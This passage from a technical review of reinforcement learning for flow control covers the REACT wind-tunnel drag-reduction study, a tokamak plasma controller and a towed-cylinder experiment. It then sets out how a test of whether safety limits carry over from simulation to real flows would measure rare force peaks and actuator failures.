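Experimenters working with real flows have often avoided the transfer from simulation by training on the hardware. In 2020, Dixia Fan and colleagues towed a cylinder through a water tank, with two small rotating cylinders behind it, and let an agent choose the rotation speeds. After tens of automated experiments, the agent found a strategy about as good as the best one from a long, planned series of tests. The team had to filter noise from the measurements for the agent to learn well. They then used simulations to check and explain the result, reversing the usual order. The agreement supports the simulator, but a designer can't infer from it how much performance a policy trained in simulation would lose in the tank. This was also a performance result, since the goal was to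 save power.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous real-time control of turbulent dynamics*, trained an agent called REACT in a wind tunnel at Imperial College London. It controlled two movable flaps at the back of a model road vehicle, using readings from 64 pressure sensors on the rear surface. Training used 300 episodes of 40 seconds each, a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 15 metres per second, the trained policy reduced drag by 3.64%, compared with 2.0% for the best of three conventional controllers. The wake behind such a vehicle tends to lean to one side and switch irregularly to the other, and the policy moved the flaps in response to keep it centred. When the team replayed the same flap movements without feedback, the drag reduction disappeared.

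Zhang and colleagues consider transfer from simulation infeasible for turbulent flows at high Reynolds numbers, although it is common in robotics and plasma control, because turbulence has an enormous number of variables and behaves chaotically. They did not test such a transfer, so this is a judgement about the resources and difficulty involved. The channel-to-wing results weaken it slightly, because a policy that senses only the flow near its own jet may not need an accurate simulation of the rest of the flow. That argument applies less well to a vehicle's wake, where the whole flow switches sides at once.

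REACT did transfer across speeds. Zhang and colleagues converted pressures and forces into dimensionless coefficients, which stay roughly constant as the speed changes, and gave the policy the Reynolds number. They trained one policy on recorded experience, and it worked without retraining at Reynolds numbers from about 162,000 to 294,000 (11 to 20 metres per second).

A policy that keeps the same force coefficients at every speed can still break a safety limit set in physical units, because aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed. The same coefficient means 3.3 times the force at 20 metres per second as at 11. If the peak side force is 6 newtons at 11 metres per second and the mounting can take 10, the policy would exceed the limit above about 14 metres per second, even though its percentage saving in drag stayed the same.

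The reward in this experiment depended on drag and the energy used by the flaps. Most of the wake became calmer, but the flaps increased sideways fluctuations close to the rear surface and added energy at intermediate frequencies. Those changes had little effect on drag. The experiment did not measure whether they would shake or wear out a real vehicle.

### A plasma controller trained under operating limits

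The tokamak controller that Jonas Degrave and colleagues presented in 2022 is a closer precedent for safety. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, which is a hot, electrically conducting gas. The researchers trained a policy in a plasma simulator to control 19 magnetic coils, then ran it without further training on a real tokamak in Lausanne. The policy held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas going at once.

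When a simulated plasma crossed an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, the episode ended and the agent received a penalty. The researchers also used this penalty to keep the agent away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly, similar to SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators. They also varied uncertain properties of the plasma during training, a form of domain randomization.

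This is good evidence that a policy trained under limits in simulation can run on a machine where those limits matter. It is weaker evidence about how often such a policy would break the limits, because the main measurements on the real machine were of how closely the plasma followed its target shape and current. The penalty was also not a CMDP cost limit. And the simulation was easier than that of a turbulent wake, since it calculated the large-scale balance between the plasma and the magnetic fields without resolving the turbulence inside the plasma.

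### What a test of safety transfer would have to measure

To test whether safety carries over from the training flow to a target flow, researchers would first have to define the same unsafe event for both, such as a side force greater than the mounting can withstand. They would then run the unchanged policy in each flow and check whether unsafe events stay within the allowed limit. They would also need to take the same measurement without control, because a wake can produce dangerous force peaks on its own.

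The measurement has to cover peaks as well as averages, and measuring peaks requires much longer records than measuring average drag. For a wing 1 metre from front to back, a Reynolds number of 200,000 corresponds to air at about 3 metres per second, so ten flow-over times last 3.3 seconds. That can be enough to estimate average drag, but if no dangerous peak occurred in that time, a researcher could be 95% confident only that such peaks occur less than about once a second, assuming they occur independently. The final wind-tunnel tests of REACT included three controlled runs of ten minutes each. If no dangerous peak occurred in half an hour, the bound would be about one every ten minutes.

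For rare events in turbulent flow, wind tunnel tests can be much more practical than simulations, provided that a failure damages only the wind-tunnel model. Running 30,000 episodes of 40 seconds, enough to bound a failure rate at 1 in 10,000, would take two weeks of tunnel time. The same number of wing simulations, each ten flow-over times long, would take about 30 billion core-hours.

The sensors would also have to be realistic. In the wing simulation, each policy received exact velocities 15 viscous lengths above the surface, which is about 1.5 millimetres in the example above. Measuring these velocities at 111,000 points on a real wing without disturbing the flow would be very difficult. REACT used pressure sensors in the vehicle's surface, which a real car could carry. A policy that has to infer the flow from surface pressure may miss the start of a harmful load, even if it reduces drag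 nearly as much on average.

Tests should also include pump and jet failures. On the NACA4412, suction and the learned policies together increased lift by 9.4%, according to the revised results. If all the pumps and jets stopped, the wing would eventually lose about 8.6% of its lift at the same angle, and the loss might briefly be greater while the flow adjusted. If only the suction failed, the rear policy would be acting on a boundary layer close to separation, the condition for which Wang and colleagues could not build a channel. A test could switch off the suction partway through a run and record the lowest lift and the largest load before the flow settled.
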